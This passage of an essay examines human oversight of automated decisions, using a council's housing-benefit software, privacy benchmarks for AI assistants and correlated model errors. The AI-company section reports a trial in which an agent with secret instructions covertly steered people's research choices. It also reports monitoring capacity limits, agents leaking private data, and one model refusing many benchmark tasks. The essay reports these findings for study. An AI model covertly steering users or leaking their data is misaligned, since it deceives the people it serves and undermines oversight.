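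Organisations are tempted to add a token human because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but courts have resisted this. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of Uber's dismissals of drivers for alleged fraud was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice heard a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to banks. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. In a 2025 case about the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet, the court added that people can demand an explanation they can understand of how a system used their data, and that handing over a formula is not enough.

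The SCHUFA ruling matters to the council because a vendor might also claim that its software only scores tenants. If caseworkers follow the score almost every time, the claim probably fails.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The change would let a company call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among the member states no longer contained the change. The original wording continues to apply unless the Council and Parliament agree to change it.

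The EU's AI Act takes a different approach. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits, so both articles would cover the housing software. (The Act bans a few practices outright, including some kinds of social scoring.)

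Article 14 makes it possible for a person to intervene, but it does not generally require a person to decide each case. A council might comply by giving one well-trained caseworker a stop button while software handles 10,000 files. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, where two competent people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

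Councils also have more time than they expected. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that legislators agreed a new timetable in May. The amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as employment and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to Digital Policy Alert, the agreement also set fixed dates for Article 26(11), the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about them.

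### American rules on bosses, doctors and therapists

California's "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 947, is more specific about what the human must do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they "primarily" rely on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

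The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absenteeism. A reviewer checks his file and finds that he was on legally protected leave, so the employer can't dismiss him based on that output. The employer must also tell dismissed employees in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the result. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lists a civil penalty of $500 per violation, which might have little effect on a large company.

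The Act doesn't define "primarily", so an employer could try to avoid the requirement by saying that the system only prompted its managers to take a look. An earlier version, summarised in an analysis for the California Legislature, would have required an independent investigation whenever a system's output assisted the decision. That version would have been harder to evade, but it would also have required an investigation when the software played only a small part.

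Rules on medical care often restrict refusals more than approvals. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change treatment on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another qualified professional must make that decision. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to personally review each such denial. An insurer can still use software to approve a claim in seconds. This asymmetry fits Wielinga's view that wrongful refusals are the worse mistake when a good should go to those who need it. A newer California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

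Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned AI from conducting therapy. Licensed therapists may use it for administrative work, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist. This is close to what Weizenbaum wanted in 1976. A legislator could support the ban for Weizenbaum's reason, that patients may come to see themselves as objects. A legislator could also support it only because chatbots sometimes give dangerous advice, which better chatbots might stop doing.

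In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that allows AI to assist judges but not to replace them in deciding cases, however advanced the technology becomes. The rule therefore doesn't depend on how good the software is. But a tired judge can still copy what the software suggests, and the rule alone would not reveal it.

### The gaps between domains

Walzer would expect different rules for different goods, but some of the differences between these laws have little to do with what the goods mean to people.

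The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, and it protected independent contractors as well as employees, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. SB 947 leaves all of these out. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that Newsom had complained of "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools. That objection to the notices may be fair, but it doesn't show that an applicant rejected by software has a weaker claim to human judgement than an employee dismissed by it. Unions can also bargain the protection away, because SB 947 exempts workers whose collective agreement explicitly waives it.

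The Act covers public employers. If the housing office were in California, a caseworker whom software flagged for slow work would have a right to human corroboration before the city dismissed her. The Act would not give that right to the tenant whose rent money the same office stopped, so the city would need another law, or its own policy, to protect him or her.

California passed other rules in the same week, including a ban on lawyers handing core work wholly to AI, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). Legislators tend to act on a problem once unions, doctors or newspapers have drawn attention to it, and benefit claimants are less organised than any of these groups.

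### A core that governments may not delegate

A general principle could cover cases that no statute mentions. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) propose one for public authorities, the "non-delegable core", which includes decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. Under their principle, a person must be present in the act of making these decisions, and supervising from a distance or reviewing the output afterwards is not enough.

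They contrast this with Weizenbaum's view that computers lack compassion and wisdom. They leave open how good an AI system's judgement might be and argue from accountability instead:

1. Government power is legitimate only if someone is accountable for using it, and others can sanction, remove or overrule that person.
2. People must be able to trace the power back, through a chain of authorisation, to those it represents.
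3. An AI system cannot bear responsibility, so a chain that ends in one leads to nobody.
4. So a person must make the decisions in the core.

The last step is doubtful. Engin and colleagues themselves describe an older arrangement in which a minister was personally responsible for every decision made under her authority, though civil servants made nearly all of them. It is not obvious why a minister who could answer for a clerk she had never met couldn't also answer for software.

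They reply that people who write the rules have not made a decision that the rules failed to anticipate. That is convincing for a tenant with an unusual excuse, since somebody has to decide what the rule should mean in her case. It is much less convincing for a speed camera, because although a speeding fine uses coercive power, the rule is clear and the driver can challenge the fine in court.

Engin and colleagues also reject using a second AI system to check the first, because that adds another step without making a person responsible for the result. They concede that software can be more consistent than a human office, and easier to inspect and contest, but they say this improves the outputs without settling who is responsible for them. That seems right, but a council could still settle it by putting a named official in charge of the whole system, giving her the power to stop it, and dismissing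 her if she runs it carelessly.

Their example of failure is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to benefit recipients. The government gradually removed human review, hundreds of thousands of debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. The scheme also estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, so a reviewer ordered to accept the averages would have approved unlawful debts too.

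The proposal's second level deals with patterns that no single decision reveals. The software wrongly flags 6% of entitled tenants in group B but only 4% in group A. An entitled tenant in group B cannot tell this from her own letter, and neither can the caseworker who reads her file. Engin and colleagues want an institution that continuously monitors such patterns and has the power to correct them. This is probably the more useful half of the proposal for the council, because having a person present in each decision would not help here.

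They count a single welfare determination as the kind of decision that belongs in the core, but leave the exact boundaries in each domain to later work. Read literally, this would have caseworkers decide all 10,000 housing claims. At 20 minutes each, that is about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs, mostly spent confirming payments nobody disputes. A more sensible approach would be to apply the principle only when the council takes something away.

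### What administrative law can teach

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on legislatures' experience of delegating power to more expert bodies to consider when people should let AI systems help govern AI, for example by deciding when a new model needs a full safety evaluation. The US Congress faces a similar difficulty with expert agencies, which may drift from their purpose or come to serve the industries they regulate.

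American courts require Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and to be very explicit when it delegates a major question. Caputo suggests similar limits for AI. People might keep some matters for themselves, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, or let AI design the rules only under close human instruction and oversight.

Judges who cannot tell whether an agency got the chemistry right can still check that it considered the whole record and gave its real reasons, not a justification it thought of later. Agencies must also announce proposed rules and consider the public's comments. For the housing office, this would mean publishing its rule for stopping payments, recording what the software used in each case, and giving tenants a chance to object before the rule changes.

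Requiring reasons works less well for software. A court can't question a language model under oath as it can an official, and Posner warned that the model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Caputo hopes that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, and monitoring of models' written reasoning may one day reveal more about an AI system's reasons than we can learn about an official's. The requirement could then work better for AI than for agencies, but the council would need evidence that this is true of the system it buys.

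He does not want to reserve every decision for people. An AI system might propose a threshold for an accountable person to accept or reject. It might also decide how to divide a safety team's testing effort, with a person approving very large shifts.

In 2024, the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes that give them their powers. By analogy, a delegate should not set the limits of its own authority. If the council lets the software decide ordinary cases, neither the software nor its vendor should define which cases are ordinary.

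### AI companies and their own reserved decisions

AI companies face the same choices about their own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how these companies are handing more of their research and development to AI agents, which carry out long tasks largely on their own. People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, but it is unclear which of these decisions the companies have committed to leave to people. Anthropic has said that it may require human approval for certain decisions but has not said which.

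Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report which decisions they reserve for people, how often those people reject deliberately flawed proposals, and every case in which an agent made a reserved decision. Reserved decisions might include approving a large training run, deploying a model inside the company, and shutting agents down. Because this would only be a duty to disclose, a company could comply by publishing a very short list, but governments and the public would know how few decisions it reserved.

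Without the request for test results, the proposal would be only paperwork. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that all needed human review, reviewing them at that rate would take nearly two years. Staff could presumably work faster in an emergency, but a promise of human review means little unless the company also says how much its reviewers can handle.

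### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

Most of these rules rely on people noticing when a machine is wrong. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. He also thinks the policies do harm, because they make faulty software look safe enough to adopt and shift the blame for its errors to front-line staff. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and then to let the public examine that case.

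The experimental evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion might suggest. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone, a fairly small gap. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to choose between options, as a reviewer does. Adding AI helped when people alone outperformed the AI, but when the AI was better, adding people made results worse.

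In the council's tests, three in four of the software's flags were wrong, and a caseworker with recent payslips would probably spot many of the errors, so this finding suggests that review should help. If the software later became more accurate than caseworkers with the same documents, the caseworkers' corrections might start to do harm.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) studied real decisions by judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have misbehaved if released, so the study estimated this using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make better use of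 relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic recent events.

This is evidence against treating an override as proof that a reviewer is thinking. But the study measures only how well judges predicted misconduct before trial. A judge who released a mother because her children had nobody else to look after them might count as a poor predictor despite having a good reason. The results of the 10% also suggest that a court could find out which judges override well and learn from them.

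Studies with language models have so far found the same pattern. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians gained little from access to a tool that outscored them.

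Physicians can also follow a language model into error. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all had AI training. Half received sound advice from ChatGPT on six cases, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The group given sound advice scored 85%, and the group given some flawed advice scored 73%. Many physicians evidently resisted some of the bad advice, but their training did not fully protect them from it.

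A 2026 Anthropic trial, reported by Pistillo and colleagues, is closer to how people will use agents. Participants made research decisions with the help of an agent that had secret instructions to favour one option, and they chose that option 86% of the time. The report does not give how often people chose it without the agent's encouragement, so the size of the effect is unclear. Models newer than GPT-4 and the 2025 version of ChatGPT will not necessarily be easier to review, because a more capable model's mistakes are probably harder to see.

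### Checking the housing office

The council can find out whether its caseworkers really decide by looking at four things.

The first is time per case. Reading 650 flagged files at 20 minutes each takes about 217 hours, or six weeks for one caseworker. At one minute each, it takes about 11 hours. A council that budgets 11 hours has in effect let the software decide, even if its policy reserves the decision for caseworkers. Averages can hide a problem, so the council should compare the time caseworkers spend on cases where they agree with the software with the time they spend on cases where they have to explain a disagreement.

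There is also a limit to how many files one person can review well. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the management term "span of control" and ask how many AI agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. The council should decide in advance what happens when a software update doubles the flags to 1,300. The backlog costs the council some money if payments continue until a caseworker signs, but the tenants bear the cost if payments stop first.

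The second check is the override rate, which the council can judge only by comparing it with how often the software is wrong. If 490 of 650 flags are wrongful, a perfect reviewer would override 75% of all flags. A rate of 5%, which might look healthy in a report, means about 33 overrides, and even if all of them were correct, 457 entitled tenants would still lose their payments.

The third is whether overrides improve decisions. Suppose two teams each override half of the flags, one at random and one after reading the files:

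| | Overrides | Entitled tenants who keep their payments | Ineligible tenants who keep their payments | Entitled tenants who lose their payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 490 |
| Random overrides | 325 | 245 | 80 | 245 |
| Careful overrides | 325 | 320 | 5 | 170 |

The council cannot tell the two teams apart by their override rate. It could instead take a random sample of these files and repeat the test it ran before signing the contract.

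The council could also slip test files into the queue, as Pistillo and colleagues recommend for AI companies. American airports test X-ray operators in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their screens. Most of this software's flags are wrong, and a caseworker who overrode all of them without reading the files would catch every planted mistake, so the test must include correct flags too. A team that caught 40 of 50 wrong flags would score 80%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. People may also be more careful when they suspect a test, so the results will probably overstate how well they usually do.

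The last check is whether the caseworker has the authority to refuse the software's recommendation. Tomašev and colleagues describe how a wide gap in status can stop junior people from raising concerns, an effect first studied among aircraft crews. A caseworker may be similarly reluctant to challenge expensive software that her manager chose. The council should require the same written explanation whether she agrees or disagrees with the software, and it should not set targets for the number of payments she stops. If she finds the same mistake in 20 files, she should be able to suspend that kind of flag while someone investigates. The council could ask her when she last refused a recommendation and what happened afterwards.

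Review will become less useful for catching mistakes if the software improves. At present, 217 hours of perfect review would prevent 490 wrongful stops, or one about every 27 minutes. If only 13 of the 650 flags were wrong, finding each one would take nearly 17 hours, and bored caseworkers might miss it anyway. The council could then reasonably check a random sample for errors and use the time saved to telephone every tenant before her payment stopped.

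If the caseworkers fail these checks, giving them more time or different instructions may help. If they still fail, the council should not keep their signatures as a formality. Because three in four flags are wrong, it should use the software only to renew payments, and let a caseworker stop a payment only after she has collected the evidence herself.

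## Apply the separation to AI systems that work in several domains

The housing software does one job, so the council can set one criterion and test whether the software follows it. A general-purpose system is harder to assign to one domain. A tenant might use a language-model assistant to dispute a bill, while her doctor uses the same model to summarise notes, her landlord uses it to compare applicants and her employer uses it to draft warnings. She might also ask it to find a flat she can afford near the hospital where she has treatment, a single task that involves housing, money and health. If the assistant remembers what she tells it, its memory will hold facts from several parts of her life together.

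The boundaries between Walzer's spheres have always depended partly on ignorance and disagreement. A landlord could not hold a tenant's illness against her if he could not find out about it, and a bad impression on one employer usually did not reach others. General-purpose systems can weaken both protections. They can also apply the standards of one role in another, for example by arguing for one side in a job that calls for neutrality.

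### Information and the setting it came from

The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven applies Walzer's theory to information. *FuturICT* (van den Hoven, Helbing and colleagues, 2012) argues that information, like other goods, has a local meaning, so the rules about who may see it should differ between spheres. Most people accept that doctors use medical records to treat them, and even to help cure strangers, but object when someone uses the same records to refuse them a mortgage, a job or a social benefit. Van den Hoven and his co-authors call this informational injustice, and think this term often describes the wrong better than "violation of privacy".

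The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who also drew on Walzer, calls her version contextual integrity. She holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) lists what such a norm specifies: the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the "transmission principle", or the terms of sharing, such as confidentiality. A doctor who tells a hospital about a patient's asthma follows the norms of medicine. He breaks them if he tells her landlord, who is the wrong recipient. The patient breaks no norm if she tells the landlord herself because she wants him to treat the damp.

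The two ideas overlap but can lead to different judgements. A landlord who refuses a tenant because she is ill acts unjustly under Walzer's theory. Under contextual integrity, whoever told him about her illness also acted wrongly, even if he lets her have the flat.

Contextual integrity also inherits a weakness from Walzer, because it starts from the norms people already have. Some of those norms are bad, and people have had little time to form norms about assistants. The participants in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* had detailed views about how the assistant should handle what they told it, but much less detailed views about the company behind it. The company also receives the information, even if the assistant shares it with nobody else.

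### Linked data, credit scores and social scoring

In *Science Facing Interoperability as a Necessary Condition of Success and Evil*, Demichelis (2022) argues that machine learning ignores the boundaries between spheres from the start. Engineers train a model to find patterns that improve its predictions, and linking more databases gives it more patterns to find. Nothing in this training excludes patterns that connect things society wants to keep apart. If diet predicts job performance, the model will rank an applicant who eats more vegetables above one who did better work.

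Demichelis cites a Chinese credit scheme whose technology director said that someone who played video games for ten hours a day would count as idle. It is unclear whether the scheme ever used such data. The example about diet is good because the prediction might be right. The rejected applicant could still reasonably object that her eating habits are not the employer's business, and making the model more accurate would not resolve that objection.

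Demichelis also gives the best argument against strict separation, which is that science advances by connecting things that seemed unrelated, as James Clerk Maxwell did with electricity and magnetism. Someone had to link records of housing and illness to learn how damp flats affect children's lungs. But finding a connection doesn't change who has a flat, so a society can let researchers look for patterns across spheres and still restrict which patterns a landlord or an employer may act on.

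Credit data shows how information gathered for one purpose can end up deciding something else. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) mentions a strong correlation between credit scores and job performance, which led some employers to use the scores in hiring. Suppose a woman loses her job and misses two card payments, which lowers her score. She then fails a credit check for her next job, so losing one job has kept her from getting another. A landlord has a better reason to look at her payment history, since he wants to know whether she will pay the rent, though a hospital bill she paid late five years ago tells him little about that.

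American federal law lets employers obtain credit reports with the applicant's written permission, but several states restrict the practice. The economists Joshua Ballance, Robert Clifford and Daniel Shoag found in a 2020 study of these restrictions that employers began asking for more education and experience instead. Blocking one piece of information may therefore only lead employers to sort applicants by another, although an applicant can at least see why an employer would ask about her experience.

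The EU's AI Act has banned one kind of cross-domain judgement, social scoring, since February 2025. The ban covers companies as well as public bodies, and it applies when all of these conditions hold:

- An AI system evaluates or classifies people, or groups of people, over a period of time.
- It does so from their social behaviour, or from personal or personality characteristics that it knows, infers or predicts.
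- The resulting score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment.
- That treatment happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or it is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

Either half of the last condition is enough. The half about unrelated contexts nearly puts Walzer's theory into law, but it leaves the meaning of "unrelated" open to dispute. Housing benefit depends on income, so the council can use tax records. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban give the contrasting example of a welfare agency that estimates fraud from data such as social media behaviour. A smartwatch's step count is plausibly related to health insurance, so an insurer could probably use it without breaking this part of the ban.

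The ban also does not cover some transfers. An assistant that mentions a user's illness to her landlord has not scored anyone, so other law, mainly data protection law, would have to address the disclosure.

### Tests of whether assistants keep information in its setting

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is one test based on contextual integrity. It gave assistants the invented life histories of ten people, averaging 147 facts each, and had the assistants write to recipients such as employers, landlords and loan officers. GPT-5 imitated people with three different attitudes to privacy and labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each message. The test counted only the labels that were the same under all three attitudes, which removed most of the debatable cases.

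Each assistant attempted every message five times, and a fact counted as leaked if it appeared even once in a message where it did not belong. GPT-4o leaked 15% of the facts it should sometimes have withheld, GPT-5 leaked 25% and Qwen-3 32B leaked 69%. GPT-4o was more cautious than GPT-5, but its messages also included fewer of the facts they needed (44%, compared with 57%).

These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the test also shows how small risks add up. With one attempt at each message, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. Suppose an assistant has a 1% chance of mentioning a user's illness in any message where it does not belong. The chance that it does so at least once in 40 such messages is

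1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%.

GPT-5 often chose the right subject but included too much detail. When it wrote to a financial aid office, it shared 82% of the necessary financial facts but also leaked 14% of the unnecessary ones. Separating facts by sphere would not have prevented this, because spheres are too coarse to determine what belongs in a particular letter. A student's aid application may need her income but not her gambling losses, and a rule that kept medical facts out of financial letters would allow both.

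Agents that can open a user's apps can leak more information. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 of these agents on 117 everyday tasks, such as sending a colleague a list. The workspace also contained information the recipient should not see.

| | Included everything the task needed | Leaked something | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% |
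| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.6% | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 15 agents | 68.8% | 67.9% | |

The agent that was best at the tasks also leaked most often, so the council could not find a discreet assistant by looking for a capable one. GPT-5.4's leak rate was low partly because it refused some tasks, and it leaked in 32% of those it attempted. These rates do not predict how often the agents leak in ordinary use, because Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios in which agents were likely to leak. Some of the cases labelled as leaks are also debatable. In one run, the user asked the agent to send Nora her remaining to-dos as a status update, and it sent all 12, including notes about the vet and the dry-cleaner, as a human assistant might have done.

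An assistant can also reveal something that nobody told it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) describes a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one conversation and a booking code in another. A directory entry in a third conversation explains that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. Each fact is harmless alone, but together they reveal that she is going to counselling, where and when. The researchers built 288 cases like this and gave the assistant ordinary tasks that did not require the secret. A small model revealed the whole secret in at least two of three attempts in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on which of six memory systems it used, and in 22.9% of cases when it could read all the past conversations.

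### Three letters from one assistant

Suppose Carla has told her AI assistant that she owes €6,000 on credit cards, has Crohn's disease and is looking for another job. She asks it to write three letters. She wants her employer to let her start late on Tuesdays for treatment, her landlord to accept this month's rent two weeks late, and her health insurer to pay for the treatment.

| | Employer | Landlord | Health insurer |
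|---|---|---|---|
| Her debts | Nothing | The date she can pay, but not what she owes on her cards | Nothing |
| Her illness | That she has regular medical appointments | Nothing | The diagnosis, treatment dates and cost |
| Her job search | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The assistant has to work out these permissions from the task as well as the recipient. If the only toilet in Carla's flat breaks, her illness is a good reason to ask the landlord for a same-day repair. If she applies for a new flat after accepting a better job, the new landlord may need to know her salary. Her employer may need more medical detail if she asks for a change to her duties, but she should decide whether to give it.

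Sometimes the norms require Carla to disclose a fact. If the form for a new insurance policy asks about existing illnesses and an assistant leaves out her Crohn's disease to protect her privacy, she could lose the cover. Withholding a fact is also different from lying about it. If the landlord writes back to ask whether she is in debt, the assistant should ask Carla how she wants to respond, not tell him that she isn't.

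The letters can also reveal private information without stating it. If the letter to Carla's employer mentions Tuesday mornings and the name of the infusion clinic, a colleague could look up what the clinic treats. The assistant therefore has to consider what the recipient could work out from the whole letter. Carla could check this too, but a user who has to approve every fact in every letter will soon stop reading them.

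### One set of values or standards for each role

Rules about information do not determine whose side an assistant should take. The same model might do the work of a landlord's solicitor, who may present only the landlord's best arguments, and of a tribunal clerk, who has to be fair to both sides when summarising the same dispute.

Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, observe that most principles for AI are general, such as fairness and avoiding harm, although people already use the same models as lawyers, doctors and translators. A general commitment to fairness does not settle whether a model should point out the weakness in its own client's case. Lawyers have debated this for centuries, and their answer differs from the one a doctor would give about a patient's records.

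Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel argue similarly in *In Conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the norms of good communication depend on the kind of discussion. A scientific claim needs evidence, a political discussion needs tolerance of people who disagree, and a story can contain many false sentences without deceiving anyone. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected would negotiate. The council's earlier difficulty about whose understanding counts would then arise again for every role the assistant plays.

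Even small preferences can be wrong for a role. A user who likes jokes in her conversations with an assistant probably doesn't want one in her letter to the rent tribunal. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2026) test whether assistants set aside a user's remembered preferences when they don't suit a message to someone else.

An important advantage of a single set of values is that users can't escape it by giving the assistant a new job title. If every standard depended on the role, someone could ask the model to act as a ruthless debt collector and then claim that threats were part of the job. Some general limits should therefore apply in every role, though it is difficult to decide when they override a professional duty.

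Asscher and Musolesi describe how to find out what a model does, but they do not say which should take priority. Suppose a tenant consults an AI legal adviser about her landlord. In the first version she is furious with him, in the second she says she would like to hurt him some day, and in the third she has bought a knife and is on her way to his house. Most people would expect the adviser to keep the first conversation confidential, and many would want it to warn someone in the third. Two models might respond the same way to the first and third versions but differently to the second, so a council that tested only the extremes would miss the difference.

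They also suggest how a developer could move the threshold by training the model to maximise

R_total = αR_prof − βD_KL(π‖π_ref).

R_prof rewards answers that fit the desired professional standard. D_KL measures how far the model's behaviour, π, has moved from its earlier behaviour, π_ref. The numbers α and β set how much each part counts, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour. The proposal is conceptual, with no test results, and somebody still has to choose the standard that R_prof rewards.

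### A request that belongs to two spheres

An employer asks an AI assistant whether a warehouse worker with a back injury can return to work, and attaches a physiotherapist's report. The request involves both medicine, where the worker is entitled to confidentiality, and employment, where the employer needs to know what the worker can safely do. The assistant can meet both needs by replying that the worker can return if he lifts nothing over 10 kilograms for six weeks, without mentioning the diagnosis. Occupational health doctors already write reports in much this way.

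The standards are harder to reconcile when a tenant who wants a larger flat asks her assistant to tell the council that her son's asthma is severe, although the doctor's letter calls it mild. As her advocate, the assistant can choose the strongest true facts, such as the two nights her son spent in hospital. It should not call the asthma severe, because the council would use that claim as medical evidence when comparing her need with other families', and the exaggeration would make one of those families wait longer.

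This suggests that, for such requests, the assistant should follow the standards of the decision its output will feed into, even if the user describes the task differently. This rule won't settle every case. If a doctor's duty to a patient really conflicts with an employer's duty to the patient's colleagues, the assistant should return the case to someone who is accountable for the choice.

### When every landlord uses the same model

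Even an assistant that keeps every secret and follows every professional standard could threaten the separation of spheres, because many decision-makers may rely on the same model. Suppose five landlords each reject 30% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five reject the same person is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If they all use the same model with the same settings and data, that chance is 30%.

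| How the landlords decide | Refused by all five | Out of 10,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.24% | 24 |
| Three share one model, two decide independently | 2.7% | 270 |
| All five share one model | 30% | 3,000 |
| All five share one model, but each accepts one in five of the people it rejects, at random | 9.8% | 983 |

In the first three rows, each landlord still rejects 30% of applicants, so none of them would notice anything different about his own decisions.

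However, the comparison with independent decisions exaggerates the harm, because landlords also agree when they decide correctly. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants cannot afford any of the flats, and all five landlords correctly reject them. Each landlord also wrongly rejects 1,000 of the other 8,000. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that all five landlords wrongly reject the same applicant is 0.125^5, so probably nobody who could afford a flat is refused everywhere. If the landlords share one model, they all wrongly reject the same 1,000 people. The council should worry about those 1,000 rather than all 3,000 applicants who are refused everywhere.

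Real systems fall between these extremes. Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues compared commercial systems for text, images and speech in 2023, and found that every available system misclassified some people's data. Later improvements mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two language models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions. A landlord who switches to another company's model may therefore reject mostly the same applicants.

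Jain and colleagues explain what is wrong with this using the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision people must get past to reach other opportunities. They adapt an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which only warriors live well and a single contest at age 16 decides who becomes one. Giving every child the same training would make the contest fairer, but a gifted musician who failed it would still have no way to live well. A bottleneck is severe when it affects many people or opportunities and is hard to avoid. Jain and colleagues think a severe bottleneck needs attention even if the decision itself is well justified.

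They distinguish five things that could vary: the parts of the algorithms, the criteria, the decision procedures, the decision-makers and the opportunities people actually get. Only the last is essential. Five landlords using programs from five different suppliers don't help an applicant if all five programs reject her. But they also imagine a society in which a single algorithm that decides everything could be tolerable, because it turns away only 1% of people, and a different 1% each year.

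This seems right about flats and jobs, where an applicant can try somewhere else, but it is less convincing about housing benefit. A tenant can apply to only one council, and two tenants with the same need should get the same answer. A tenant whom the software wrongly rejects needs an appeal, and more varied decisions from the council would not help her much. We also should not want a second, easier route to becoming a surgeon just because the existing exam is strict.

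Walzer's theory is most at risk when the same model works in several spheres. He expected different people to succeed at different things, so that few would lose everywhere. Suppose a landlord, an employer and a lender each reject 30% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, all three will reject 2.7% of the people who apply to all of them. But if they all use one model that marks people down for something irrelevant, such as a two-year gap in their work history, the figure could approach 30%. Someone who had spent two years caring for her mother could lose the flat, the job and the loan, even though the three shared no information and each might be using what it believed was the right criterion.

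### What the remedies cost

The council could run separate deployments, with one assistant for housing and another for social care, each with its own records. *PiSAs* (2026), which tests agents that serve several people, shows the risk of not doing so, since a single agent shared by all users exposes every type of private fact by design. With separate deployments, however, a tenant would have to explain her situation twice, and both assistants could still make the same mistakes if they use the same model.

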